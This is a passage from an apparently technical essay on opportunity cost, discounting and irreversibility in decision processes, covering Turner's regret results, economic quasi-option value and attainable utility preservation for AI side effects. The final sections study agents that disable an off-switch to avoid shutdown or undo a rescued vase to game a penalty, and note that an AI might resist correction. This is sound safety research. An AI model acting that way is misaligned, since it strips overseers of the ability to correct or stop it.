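| 2 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 22 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| No route | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent with γ = 0.99 is patient by most standards, but if it takes a step that needs 100 more to undo, it still loses 63% of the value it could have obtained for this goal. The loss is small only when the return trip is short compared with the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). For any γ below 1, reversible and irreversible steps therefore differ in degree, and the distinction becomes sharp only as γ approaches 1.

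### Long-run average reward

In a finite world where each action has only one possible result, an agent with a stationary policy eventually revisits a state and then repeats the same cycle forever. Turner uses the standard result that, as γ approaches 1, the scaled optimal value tends to the average reward around the best cycle the agent can reach. For the goal P, the best cycle is staying at P, with an average reward of 1, while for the goal C it is moving back and forth between C and a neighbour, with an average of 1/2.

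Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that the average doesn't depend on any reward the agent gathers in finite time. It therefore leaves out whatever happens before the agent settles into its cycle, which is why the cost of a reversible step disappears. An agent at G can walk to P and then do whatever an agent at P would do. The walk takes a finite time and doesn't affect the average, so the best average from G is at least as high as from P. The same argument works from P to G, so the two are equal.

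An environment is *communicating* if the agent can get from any state to any other. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) states that the best long-run average reward in such an environment is the same from every starting state.

Chance doesn't change this, provided the agent can keep trying. On the icy road, an agent that sets out from C for G fails one time in five, but it can return and try again. The probability of n failures in a row is 0.2ⁿ, which tends to 0. In a larger finite world, every trip has at least some probability p > 0 of being completed within a fixed number of steps, so the probability of n failures in a row is at most (1−p)ⁿ.

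The environment doesn't have to be communicating. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) uses a weaker condition, which allows states that the agent will eventually leave for good under every policy, as long as it can travel freely among the rest. Suppose a one-way corridor leads to C. Leaving the corridor is irreversible, but it doesn't change the best long-run average, because the agent could never have stayed there. An irreversible step has a lasting opportunity cost only if it rules out something the agent could have kept doing.

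A small risk of getting stuck does change the result. Suppose that each time the agent leaves G for C, it has a 1% chance of falling into a hole it can't leave, where it earns nothing. For the goal P, the agent then loses a share of 1 − 0.99γ² by being at G instead of P. At γ = 0.9 this is 19.8%, compared with 19% without the hole, so the risk hardly matters. At γ = 0.9999 it is just over 1%, and nearly all of that comes from the hole, because greater patience shrinks only the loss from delay.

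### Losing access to lasting futures

An optimal average measures how well the agent can do for one goal. To see how a step affects all goals at once, we need the list of ways the agent could spend its time in the long run. Each of these is a *recurrent state distribution*, which gives the share of its time that the agent eventually spends in each state. It is the limit of a visit distribution multiplied by 1−γ as γ approaches 1.

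The three-state world has four of them: spending all the time at P, all of it at G, half at C and half at P, or half at C and half at G. All four are available from every state, so each goal's best average is the same wherever the agent starts. If the agent can't leave G, then once there it can only stay. From P, it can still stay at P, alternate between C and P, or go to G and stay there.

Once we add their mixtures, the inclusion test for opportunity cost works on these lists as it did on sets of outcomes. The next table applies the test to the first move from C. The costs are scaled, and the middle columns use the goals P and G.

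| Version of the world | Cost of going to G, for goal P | Cost of going to P, for goal G | Type of cost in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can leave both P and G | γ − γ³, tending to 0 | γ − γ³, tending to 0 | None |
| It can leave P but not G | γ, tending to 1 | γ − γ³, tending to 0 | One-way |
| It can leave neither | γ, tending to 1 | γ, tending to 1 | Two-way |

All three versions have a two-way cost for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. If we compare long-run averages instead, only the version where the agent can't leave either place has one. In the middle version, an extremely patient agent that doesn't know what it will want should go to P, since it gives up almost nothing by going there.

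Turner proved a related result about the attainable utility distance, the average difference in optimal value between two states over randomly drawn goals. Suppose state A keeps some of the lasting futures available at a starting point, and state B keeps only some of A's. As γ approaches 1, with the distance scaled by 1−γ, B is at least as far from the starting point as A. B is strictly farther if it lacks any of A's futures that is strictly best for some goal. Turner's proof compares the states goal by goal. Removing a future never raises the best average reward still available, and lowers it for every goal that favoured that future over all the others. When the rewards come from a continuous distribution, those goals have a positive probability, so the average difference grows.

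For example, suppose an agent can settle in any of three rooms, and each room's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The best of the three rooms is worth 0.75 on average, the best of two is worth about 0.67, and a single room is worth 0.5. A step that closes off one room therefore lowers the average reward of the best available room by about 0.08, and a step that closes off two lowers it by 0.25.

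With the same random rewards in the three-state world, the effect of patience on the unscaled distance between P and G depends on whether the agent can leave G. If it can, the distance is 0.55 at γ = 0.9 and tends to about 0.58 as γ approaches 1. If it can't, the distance grows roughly as 0.2/(1−γ), reaching about 20 at γ = 0.99.

An agent's long-run options matter less when it discounts future reward heavily. Turner compares two states. In one, the agent can immediately choose between two places to settle. In the other, it must wait one step but can then choose among three. With uniformly random rewards, the second state gives the agent more power exactly when the discount factor γ is above 2/3, because at lower values the third option doesn't make up for the delay.

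### Losses that the average ignores

Missing a finite number of rewards doesn't lower the long-run average. The agent from the introduction that spends a thousand steps at G and then settles at P has an average of 1 for the goal P, the highest possible, even though it has missed 1,001 visits to P. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, describe the average as "often too asymptotic" for this reason.

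The mathematician David Blackwell proposed a stricter standard. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Every such policy also has the best possible average, but some policies with the best average are not Blackwell optimal. For every γ between 0 and 1, going straight to P beats waiting at G for a thousand steps, so a policy that waits is not Blackwell optimal.

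Between the two standards lies a measure called *bias*, the total amount by which an agent's rewards exceed or fall short of its long-run average. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) uses it to choose among policies with the same average. For the goal P, an agent that heads for P and stays there has a bias of 0 if it starts at P, −1 if it starts at C and −2 if it starts at G. When γ is close to 1,

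optimal value ≈ best average/(1−γ) + bias.

The average is the same at P and G, so it cancels when we subtract one value from the other. This leaves the difference in bias, which is the loss of 2 from the start of the section. The same cancellation happens at every fork. If s₂ is d steps from s₁, the loss for the goal of being at s₁ tends to d times the best average for that goal. For the goal C, an agent one step away loses 1 × 1/2. If the agent can never return to s₁, the average is 0, but an agent that starts at s₂ with no route to s₁ still misses the single visit.

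So the earlier theorem for γ below 1 still holds as γ rises. Every fork keeps its two-way cost, and the loss in points doesn't shrink to zero. But when the agent can come back, the total keeps growing, and the loss becomes a vanishing proportion of it.

In an example from Boone and Tuynman, one policy has a long-run average reward of 2, and another has an average of 2 + θ but a worse start. If θ is exactly 0, the policy with the better start is preferable. If θ is positive, however small, a sufficiently patient agent should accept the worse start. In the limit, temporary losses therefore matter only as a tie-breaker between policies with the same long-run average. This is a problem for an agent that has to learn its rewards from noisy experience, because no amount of data can establish that θ is exactly 0.

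That tie between policies disappears as soon as a reward changes slightly. The tie between P and G in the three-state world comes from the routes between them, so the best averages from P and G stay equal whatever the rewards are.

Rounding can also erase the tie-breaker. At γ = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, the goal P is worth 10,000,000,000 at P and 9,999,999,998 at G, and a computer that keeps eight significant digits rounds both to the same number. Dewanto and Gallagher describe the resulting paradox, in which someone who wants a Blackwell optimal policy should choose a high discount factor, but not one too close to 1, because rounding may then leave only the average and the bias for comparing policies.

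### When patience changes the best action

γ can change which option has an opportunity cost, as well as how large that cost is. In the earlier example with a reward of 1 at G and 3 at P, leaving G has an opportunity cost when γ is below 1/3, and staying at G has one when γ is above 1/3.

Turner calls such a change an *optimal policy shift* and works out exactly where one can happen when actions have certain results. Suppose the agent is at s. Some goal makes its best move depend on γ if and only if the agent can move from s to two states a and b, where b leads in one step to a state x that a doesn't, and at least one of these conditions holds:

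- the agent can't go directly from s to x
- from a, the agent can neither stay put nor move to b.

At G, if a is G itself and b is C, a shift is possible because the agent can step to P from C but not from G. This is the simplest form of delayed gratification, in which the agent gives up a reward now to reach a place it can't reach directly. At C, no shift is possible because the agent can go directly to either P or G and stay there, so it gains nothing by waiting. For a given goal, an agent at C should make the same first move at every γ, even though the cost of the wrong move in the scaled example rises from almost nothing to 0.385 and then falls back.

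Write c, g and p for the rewards at C, G and P. An agent at G has a shift only if c < g < p, and it should leave when

γ > (g − c)/(p − c).

With random rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, one goal in six has this order, and the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So the best choice at G has yet to shift for (1−γ)/6 of all goals, which is 1.7% at γ = 0.9 and 0.17% at γ = 0.99. The proportion stays above zero for any γ below 1, because when P is only very slightly better than G, only an extremely patient agent should cross. Turner gives a similar example, where some goals also remain unsettled at every such γ.

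For each individual goal, the optimal policies stop changing once the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the standard proof. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the difference between two policies' values is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many discount factors. Because a finite world has finitely many states and stationary policies, there is some γ below 1 beyond which no two policies change rank. Any policy that is optimal beyond that point stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

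They also define the *Blackwell discount factor*, above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, and give an upper bound for it when the rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. The three-state world shows why a bound is possible. If its rewards must be whole numbers from 0 to 100, the threshold (g − c)/(p − c) can't exceed 99/100, so no goal's optimal policy changes once γ is above 0.99. Allowing finer differences between rewards moves this bound closer to 1.

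As an agent becomes more patient, its best choice can switch and then switch back. Suppose one route gives a reward of 0.1 on the first step, nothing on the second and 1 on every step after that. A second route gives nothing on the first step, 1 on the second and nothing afterwards. Measured from the first step, the first route is worth 0.1 + γ²/(1−γ) and the second is worth γ. The agent should take the first route if γ is below about 0.115, the second if γ is between about 0.115 and 0.435, and the first again if γ is higher. In the middle range, the agent is patient enough to wait a step for the single reward of 1, but not patient enough to prefer the permanent rewards that start one step later.

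If a goal rewards only one place and actions have certain results, the shortest route there is best at every γ. When results depend on chance, the best choice can change with γ. For example, if the agent can either take an even chance of arriving now, with no second attempt, or arrive for certain one step later, it should gamble when γ is below 1/2 and take the slower route when γ is above 1/2.

### In more than one place at once

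Turner credited Rohin Shah with the remark that an infinitely farsighted agent could in a sense be in more than one place at the same time. This makes sense in the three-state world if "infinitely farsighted" means that only long-run averages count. An agent at G can achieve an average of 1 for the goal G, and also for the goal P, exactly as if it were at P, so as far as its abilities are concerned, it might as well be in both places.

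This reading depends on the agent being able to travel between P and G. If neither has an exit, an agent that has entered G can do nothing for the goal P, however patient it is. Turner presented a limit on farsightedness as equivalent to the agent being unable to be in two places at once. Such a limit is enough to give every real choice an opportunity cost, but some choices have one without it. When steps are irreversible, a two-way cost can remain even if only the infinitely distant future matters.

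The remark is also more accurate about the agent's abilities than about its plans. From G, the agent could achieve an average of 1 for either goal, but only by following a different plan for each. If it stays at G forever, it earns nothing for the goal P, and the scaled cost of that plan from C is γ, the same as if G had no exit. Any single plan that settles into a routine has to divide the agent's time among P, C and G, in long-run shares that add up to 1.

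An agent can try to avoid this by never settling in one place. Suppose it alternates between P and G, and makes each stay ten times as long as all the time before it. At the end of each stay, it has spent over 90% of its life so far in that place and under 10% in the other, so the running average for each place never converges. Someone who looked only at the best moments for each goal would conclude that the agent was almost always in both places, while someone who looked only at the worst moments would conclude that it was rarely in either.

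## Why no single plan serves every goal

If each goal needs a different plan, an agent that must choose a plan before it knows which goal matters risks losing value. Turner's dissertation shows that if a goal and its reverse are both possible, every plan loses at least half of the attainable value for one of them.

### The share of value a plan gives up

The cost of a plan, V\* − V, is a poor way to compare losses across goals because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing by V\* removes that dependence, but the result still changes when a constant is added to every reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent at C goes to G and stays there. For the goal P, this plan earns 0 and the best plan earns 9, so the agent loses 100%. If we add 1 to the reward of every state, every plan earns 10 more. The ranking of plans stays the same, but the agent now appears to lose only 9 out of 19, or 47%.

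Turner avoids both problems by comparing the plan with the worst plan as well as the best. **The proportional regret of a plan, for a given goal, is**

(V\* − V) / (V\* − V_min),

where V_min is the value of the worst plan for that goal from the same starting point. The best plan has a proportional regret of 0 and the worst has 1. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change either difference, and multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the ratio. In the example, the regret is 9/9 before we add 1 to the rewards and (19 − 10)/(19 − 10) afterwards. If the best and worst plans are equally good, nothing the agent does matters for that goal, and Turner sets the regret to 0.

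Proportional regret does not depend on how much reward is at stake. Suppose the agent can only choose between two parking spaces, and a goal gives one very slightly more reward than the other. Parking in the worse space then has a proportional regret of 1. A high figure therefore means the agent did badly compared with its other plans, though the loss might be small.

### A goal and its reverse

Reversing the sign of every reward turns the best plan into the worst and the worst into the best. For the reversed goal, the best plan is worth −V_min, the worst is worth −V\*, and a plan that was worth V is worth −V. Its proportional regret is therefore

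(V − V_min) / (V\* − V_min),

which is 1 minus its regret for the original goal. The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. This is Turner's "no free lunch" theorem. It also covers goals that become the exact reverse only after we rescale the rewards or add a constant, because neither change affects proportional regret.

Suppose an agent at C alternates between C and P forever, with γ = 0.9. For the goal P, it earns 4.74, while the best plan earns 9 and the worst earns 0, so its regret is 47%. For the goal of avoiding P, it earns −4.74, while the best plan earns 0 and the worst earns −9, so its regret is 53%.

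If an agent considers a goal and its reverse equally likely, its average regret is exactly one half whatever it does, so average regret gives it no reason to prefer any plan.

The theorem requires a goal for which one plan is better than another, and the reverse of that goal. Turner gives two conditions that together guarantee both. First, the class of goals must include every reward function with rewards in some range, such as 0 to 1. Second, the agent must have more than one visit distribution available if γ is between 0 and 1, or more than one recurrent state distribution (a way of dividing its time in the long run) if γ = 1.

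These conditions are enough because two different distributions must give some state different probabilities. One distribution ranks higher under the goal that gives 1 to that state and 0 to the rest, and swapping the 1 and the 0s reverses the ranking. If only one distribution is available, Turner writes that the agent "makes no meaningful choices", and every plan has a regret of 0 for every goal.

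So for whole plans, meaningful choice entails a large loss for some goal, even in the limit where γ = 1. With enough patience, the loss from a reversible step can be negligible, but a single plan still can't be good for both a goal and its reverse.

Reversed goals may seem artificial, but two quite ordinary goals can be each other's reverse.

### Compromises between goals

In the world of A and B, the agent can stay or cross at every step. One goal rewards being at A, and the other rewards being at B. The two rewards add up to 1 at each state, so each is the negative of the other plus a constant. At γ = 1, an agent that spends a share x of its time at A loses 1 − x for goal A and x for goal B. Alternating between the two states loses half for each goal, and no plan has a smaller worst-case loss.

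Discounting makes these losses slightly unequal. At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at A and alternates loses 53% for goal A and 47% for goal B, because it reaches B before it first returns to A. It could instead toss a coin at the start to decide whether to stay at A or move to B permanently. Its expected loss would then be exactly half for each goal at every discount factor, but after the toss it would lose everything for one of them.

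Alternating between A and B was the earlier example of a dominated plan, but it limits the worst-case loss best when γ = 1. A plan can be a good compromise between goals without being the best for any of them.

Adding possible goals can increase the worst-case loss. In the three-state world, suppose γ = 1 and the goal might be P, G or C. The best average rewards for these goals are 1, 1 and 1/2. The best compromise is to repeat a ten-step round of one step at C, four at P, one at C and four at G. The agent then spends 40% of its time at P, 40% at G and 20% at C, and loses 60% of the best average reward whichever goal it has. To lose less than that for all three goals, it would have to spend more than 40% of its time at P, more than 40% at G and more than 20% at C, which adds up to more than 100%. With ten places that the agent can move between freely and stay in, any of which might be the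 goal, the smallest possible worst-case loss is 90%.

Researchers in multi-objective planning usually describe such trade-offs with a *Pareto front*, the set of plans for which no other plan does better on one goal without doing worse on another. With the goals P and G, going back and forth between C and P isn't on the front, because staying at P is better for P and no worse for G. With the goals A and B, every plan is on the front, so the front doesn't help the agent choose. Weighting the goals would settle the choice, but usually in favour of an extreme plan. At γ = 1, if A has even slightly more weight than B, the agent should spend all its time at A. A single plan can be best for every goal only if the front shrinks to one point, which can't happen if the goals include both a goal and its reverse and the agent's choice affects how well it does on them.

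### Learning the goal later

The half-loss theorem assumes that the agent never learns which goal is the true one. Turner also considers an agent that follows some policy for t steps, after which a supervisor can switch it to the best policy for the true goal. Turner calls this assumption optimistic, since a real supervisor might not know the best policy and an AI agent might resist correction or move out of reach.

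Suppose that, wherever the agent is after t steps, it can be sure of returning to its starting point in k more. **Its proportional regret is then at most 1 − γ^(t+k), whatever the goal.**

To prove this, let n = t + k and consider a slower agent that completes the round trip before it starts to pursue the true goal. If the round trip earns L, this agent earns L + γⁿV\* in total. The cost of its plan is therefore

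(1 − γⁿ)V\* − L.

The agent could also have repeated the round trip forever, which would earn L/(1 − γⁿ). The worst plan earns no more than that, so the gap between the best and worst plans is at least V\* − L/(1 − γⁿ). This bound is the cost above divided by 1 − γⁿ, so the slower agent's regret can't exceed 1 − γⁿ. An agent that pursues the goal as soon as it learns the goal does at least as well.

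If the agent learns its goal and gets back within ten steps in total, it loses at most 9.6% at γ = 0.99 and at most 1% at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.9 it can lose up to 65%, because the effective horizon is only ten steps.

The three-state world shows that the limit can't be lower in general. Suppose an agent at C steps to G and then learns that its goal is P. At γ = 0.9 it earns 7.29, when the most it could have earned was 9 and the least was 0, so its regret is 1.71/9 = 19%. Here t and k are both 1, so the limit is 1 − 0.9², which is also 19%.

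Turner shows that the loss disappears at γ = 1 in any environment where the agent can reach every state from every other, no matter what it did before the correction. Turner also conjectured that choosing γ close enough to 1 makes the loss as small as we like. When actions are deterministic, this follows from the limit above, because the agent never needs more steps to get back than there are states.

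### When correction comes too late

Correction doesn't help if the agent has already made an irreversible choice. If neither P nor G has an exit, an agent that goes to G and then learns that its goal is P has a regret of 1, however patient it is and however soon it learns this. Going to P first also gives a regret of 1 if the goal turns out to be G.

Two irreversible steps can also have the same worst case even when one is much better than the other. Suppose an agent must enter either a room with no exit or a hall that leads to ten other rooms with no exits. After that step, it learns which of the eleven rooms it should be in. Both options have a worst-case regret of 1, since the agent can't reach the ten rooms from the single room or the single room from the hall. But if all eleven rooms are equally likely, the agent has a 10/11 chance of that regret if it enters the single room and only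 a 1/11 chance if it enters the hall. Turner gives a similar example and concludes that minimising worst-case regret is too strict a standard when steps are irreversible. To explain why the hall is better, we have to consider how likely the different goals are.

### Not knowing what one will want

Economists have studied a similar problem for people who don't know their future tastes. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered someone who chooses a menu now and one item from it later. If people knew what they would want, a menu would be worth as much as its best item, and combining two menus would never be better than having the better one. Kreps allowed the combined menu to be strictly better than either, requiring only that the person rank every menu at least as high as any smaller menu it contains.

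For example, suppose someone packing for a trip doesn't know whether the weather will be cold or warm. A coat is worth 3 to them if it is cold and 0 if it is warm, while sandals are worth 0 if it is cold and 2 if it is warm. These values are already weighted by the probability of each kind of weather. Packing only the coat is therefore worth 3 and packing only the sandals 2, but packing both is worth 5, because the traveller can wear whichever suits the weather.

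Kreps's theorem gives the conditions under which someone's ranking of menus has this form. The value of a menu M is

U(M) = Σ (the highest u(x, s) for any item x in M),

where the sum runs over possible future tastes s, and u(x, s) is the weighted value of item x under taste s. With finitely many items, a complete and consistent ranking of menus has this form exactly when it meets two conditions. One is the preference for flexibility. The other is that if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them still brings none after the menu has grown in other ways. A traveller who gains nothing by adding a thin jacket to a coat also gains nothing by adding it to a coat and sandals.

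The formula satisfies the second condition because if the jacket adds nothing, it isn't better than everything already on the menu under any taste, and enlarging the menu can't change that. The other half of the theorem, that any ranking with both properties fits some list of tastes, is harder to prove.

Turner's measure of power has the same form, since it takes the best the agent can do for each goal and then averages over goals. With a single plan the order is reversed, because the agent must fix the plan before knowing the goal. The traveller gets at most 3, the larger of the two totals, if they can carry only one item, but 3 + 2 = 5 if they can choose after seeing the weather.

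We can't infer from the formula what tastes people expect to have. Doubling the likelihood of cold weather while halving the value of everything in the cold leaves every u(x, s) unchanged, and quite different lists of tastes can sometimes produce the same ranking of menus. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) reduced the ambiguity by considering menus of lotteries, which makes the set of possible future preferences essentially unique. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, such as a party guest who wants one glass of wine but knows that a second will be hard to refuse.

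### The value of delaying an irreversible step

If options are valuable to someone who will learn more later, an irreversible act gives up value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) made this argument about developing natural areas, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The omitted value became known as *quasi-option value*.

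Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model. In each of two periods, someone decides whether to preserve or develop a piece of land. Development is permanent, and the second period's benefits become known when that period begins. Quasi-option value is the difference between

- the expected benefit in the second period if the decision-maker waits for the news and then picks the better option
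- the expected benefit of the option that looks better in advance.

It can't be negative, because the better option after the news is always at least as good as the one the decision-maker would have picked without it.

In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) considers a project that costs 1 and is equally likely to pay 4 or nothing. An investor who goes ahead now expects to gain 2 − 1 = 1. An investor who waits will know the payoff before deciding, so they will gain 3 in the good case and avoid the project in the bad one. Their expected gain is 1.5, but it comes a period later, so we multiply it by a discount factor β.

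| Discount factor β | Build now | Wait, but learn nothing (β) | Wait and learn (1.5β) | Quasi-option value (0.5β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.45 |

Waiting is better when β is above 2/3, because the value of the information, 0.5β, then exceeds the loss from delay, 1 − β.

The case for waiting depends on the project being irreversible. Suppose the investor could get the full cost back in the second period if the project failed. Building now would then be worth 1 + 0.5β, which is more than the 1.5β from waiting for any β below 1, so the investor should build at once.

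The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who treat the lost option as an opportunity cost of investing. This is opportunity cost in the economists' sense because it is measured by the investor's own expected benefits. At β = 0.9, an investor who builds now gives up an alternative worth 1.35 to get 1. Turner's comparison would instead treat the good and bad cases as separate goals, with waiting better for one and building now better for the other.

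Combining the goals into a single figure requires a common unit as well as probabilities. The investor measures both cases in money, but an agent that might want to be at P or at G has no such unit. Someone has to decide how much a point for P is worth compared with a point for G before the agent can calculate the value of waiting. One convention, proportional regret, treats the gap between the best and worst plans as equal for every goal.

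The argument is also less straightforward when the decision is a matter of degree. The prospect of better information never strengthens the case for acting now in an all-or-nothing choice like Traeger's, but it sometimes does when a firm can choose how much to invest. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) discusses a firm that buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Expecting better information can make the firm buy more machinery or less, depending on how easily workers can replace machines and on the returns to scale. Narain and colleagues argue that such cases are less of a problem than earlier writers thought, partly because buying less isn't always the more flexible choice. They accept that there are real exceptions but consider them too special to matter much in practice.

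In Rauchs and Willinger's (1996) *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, participants in a laboratory experiment chose a portfolio and later made an investment. Those who expected more information before the second decision tended to choose more reversible positions in the first, as Henry's result predicts.

Estimates vary on how much this matters in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests are worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, the implied value of waiting a year for more information was over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement.

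### What waiting costs

The main objection to keeping options open is that waiting has a cost too. Arrow and Fisher accepted this. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never claimed irreversible acts are always wrong, only that irreversibility lowers an act's benefits, which the decision-maker should then weigh against its costs as usual. Fisher and Hanemann were replying to the economist Myrick Freeman, who had argued that quasi-option value could be negative. They thought he had confused it with the overall advantage of waiting. In Traeger's example with β = 0.5, the quasi-option value is 0.25, but waiting still leaves the investor 0.25 worse off than building now.

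The three-state world gives a similar trade-off. Suppose neither P nor G has an exit, the goal is equally likely to be P or G, and an agent at C can wait there until it learns which. If it goes to P or G immediately, its expected proportional regret is 1/2. If it waits t steps and then goes to the goal, its proportional regret is 1 − γ^t. Waiting is better if the agent will learn the goal within 6 steps at γ = 0.9, or within 68 at γ = 0.99.

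The more confident the agent is, the less time it should spend waiting. If it is 90% sure that the goal is P, going there immediately has an expected regret of 10%. At γ = 0.99, waiting is better only if the agent learns the goal within 10 steps. At γ = 0.9, waiting even one step reduces the reward by 10%, so the agent gains nothing by it.

Waiting can also close off options. Some people argue for postponing action on climate change until the science improves, because money spent on controlling emissions might not be recoverable. But the OECD chapter points out that warming and its damage continue in the meantime, and some of that may also be irreversible. Neither choice keeps every option open, so irreversibility alone doesn't show which is more cautious.

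Waiting does not always provide information, either. Freeman considered cases where the only way to learn about a development is to start it. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for doing some development now, and give the example of drilling exploratory wells off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil. They think such cases are less common in decisions about conservation, because scientists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Even when learning does require some development, the right amount depends on how much people can learn from a small trial. If a few wells are enough to show whether there is oil, the company can drill those and leave the rest of the coast alone until it knows.

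## Designing agents that preserve the ability to pursue other goals

Turner came to opportunity cost through a practical problem with AI agents. Designers often leave something out of the goal they give an agent, and correcting the goal later helps only if the agent hasn't already ruined what they wanted. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine because nobody told it not to, changing its reward function the next day won't repair the machine. The designers also can't list everything the robot shouldn't break.

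A broken machine makes many goals harder to reach, including goals that have little to do with what the designers want. So an agent that avoids changing its ability to reach some arbitrary goals might also keep its ability to reach the right one, even if nobody can specify it. Turner calls this method *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP.

### What the agent pays for a step

The agent earns its task reward minus a penalty. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) gives the formula

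R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

- R(s, a) is the reward the designers specified for taking action a in state s.
- Penalty(s, a) is the sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| over a list of auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent can collect for goal i if it starts with action a, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing for one step.
- Scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability if it does nothing. Dividing by it means that multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten makes no difference.
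- λ sets the weight of the penalty. It should be higher if the designers have more doubts about the task reward.

Suppose an agent is at G in the three-state world, where doing nothing means staying. The auxiliary goals are P, G and C, and γ = 0.9.

| Auxiliary goal | Q if it stays at G | Q if it steps to C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7.29 | 8.10 | 0.81 |
| G | 10.00 | 9.10 | 0.90 |
| C | 4.26 | 4.74 | 0.47 |
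| Total | 21.55 | | 2.18 |

The penalty divided by the scale is about 0.10. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner's first experiments, this lowers the step's reward by about 0.07, so a task reward of 1 becomes about 0.93.

An agent can't avoid the penalty by acting carefully. Two different states have different values under almost every goal, so if the auxiliary goals are random, the agent incurs a penalty whenever its action leads to a different state than doing nothing would. The method can therefore distinguish harmless actions from damaging ones only by the size of the penalty.

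Suppose there is also a pit beside G, with no way out and no reward for any auxiliary goal. The next table compares stepping to C with jumping into the pit, again with λ = 0.67.

| Discount factor γ | Cost of stepping to C | Cost of jumping into the pit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.67 |

As γ approaches 1, the opportunity cost of stepping to C shrinks towards zero, as it does for any reversible step, while the pit still removes nearly all attainable value. At γ = 0.5 the two costs are similar. AUP therefore needs auxiliary goals with a long horizon to distinguish movement from damage. Turner saw the same pattern in experiments, where agents with a low γ were penalized heavily just for moving around.

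### Why gains count as well

Turner penalises an agent for gains as well as losses in its ability to reach a goal, because designers must be able to correct the agent. Suppose someone is about to switch it off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve anything, but if it disables the switch, it can still pursue every auxiliary goal. Disabling the switch is therefore a large gain compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not count it.

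The one-step formula can miss most of this gain too. Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the value of doing nothing once and then pursuing goal i optimally, which might include disabling the switch one step later. In Turner's example, the penalty is only 1 point, even though staying on is worth 1/(1−γ) more than shutting down, or 250 points at γ = 0.996. The remedy is to look further ahead, comparing an action followed by several steps of waiting with waiting throughout.

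The penalty also depends on the baseline used to measure change. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it is penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and has a reason to stop them. If it compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it may undo its own work. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt is penalized at every later step in which the vase is intact, because the vase would have broken without it. The agent does best by collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt. Turner instead compares each action with doing nothing from the agent's present state, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once.

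### Experiments in small worlds

Turner tested these choices in five gridworlds, small worlds made of squares. Each had one tempting side effect: pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a moving pallet. The agents trained for 6,000 episodes, by default with 30 random auxiliary reward functions. Completing the task scored 1 point, and the side effect subtracted 2 points, a penalty the agent never observed.

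| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, looking several steps ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
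| AUP, penalising only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The agent with no penalty passed the last two tests because it had no reason to interfere. In the off-switch world, passing meant accepting shutdown and leaving the task unfinished. In the crate world, about five auxiliary goals were enough, far too few for one to resemble the designers' goal by luck.

A rival method, relative reachability, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. It failed the off-switch and vase tests, but Turner expects it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalised gains in reachability. So these experiments are better evidence for those two design choices than for measuring the agent's ability to pursue goals instead of its ability to reach states.

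λ also has a narrow useful range. Reaching the target ended the episode and left the agent with no ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty equalled the whole scale. The net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished.

### SafeLife

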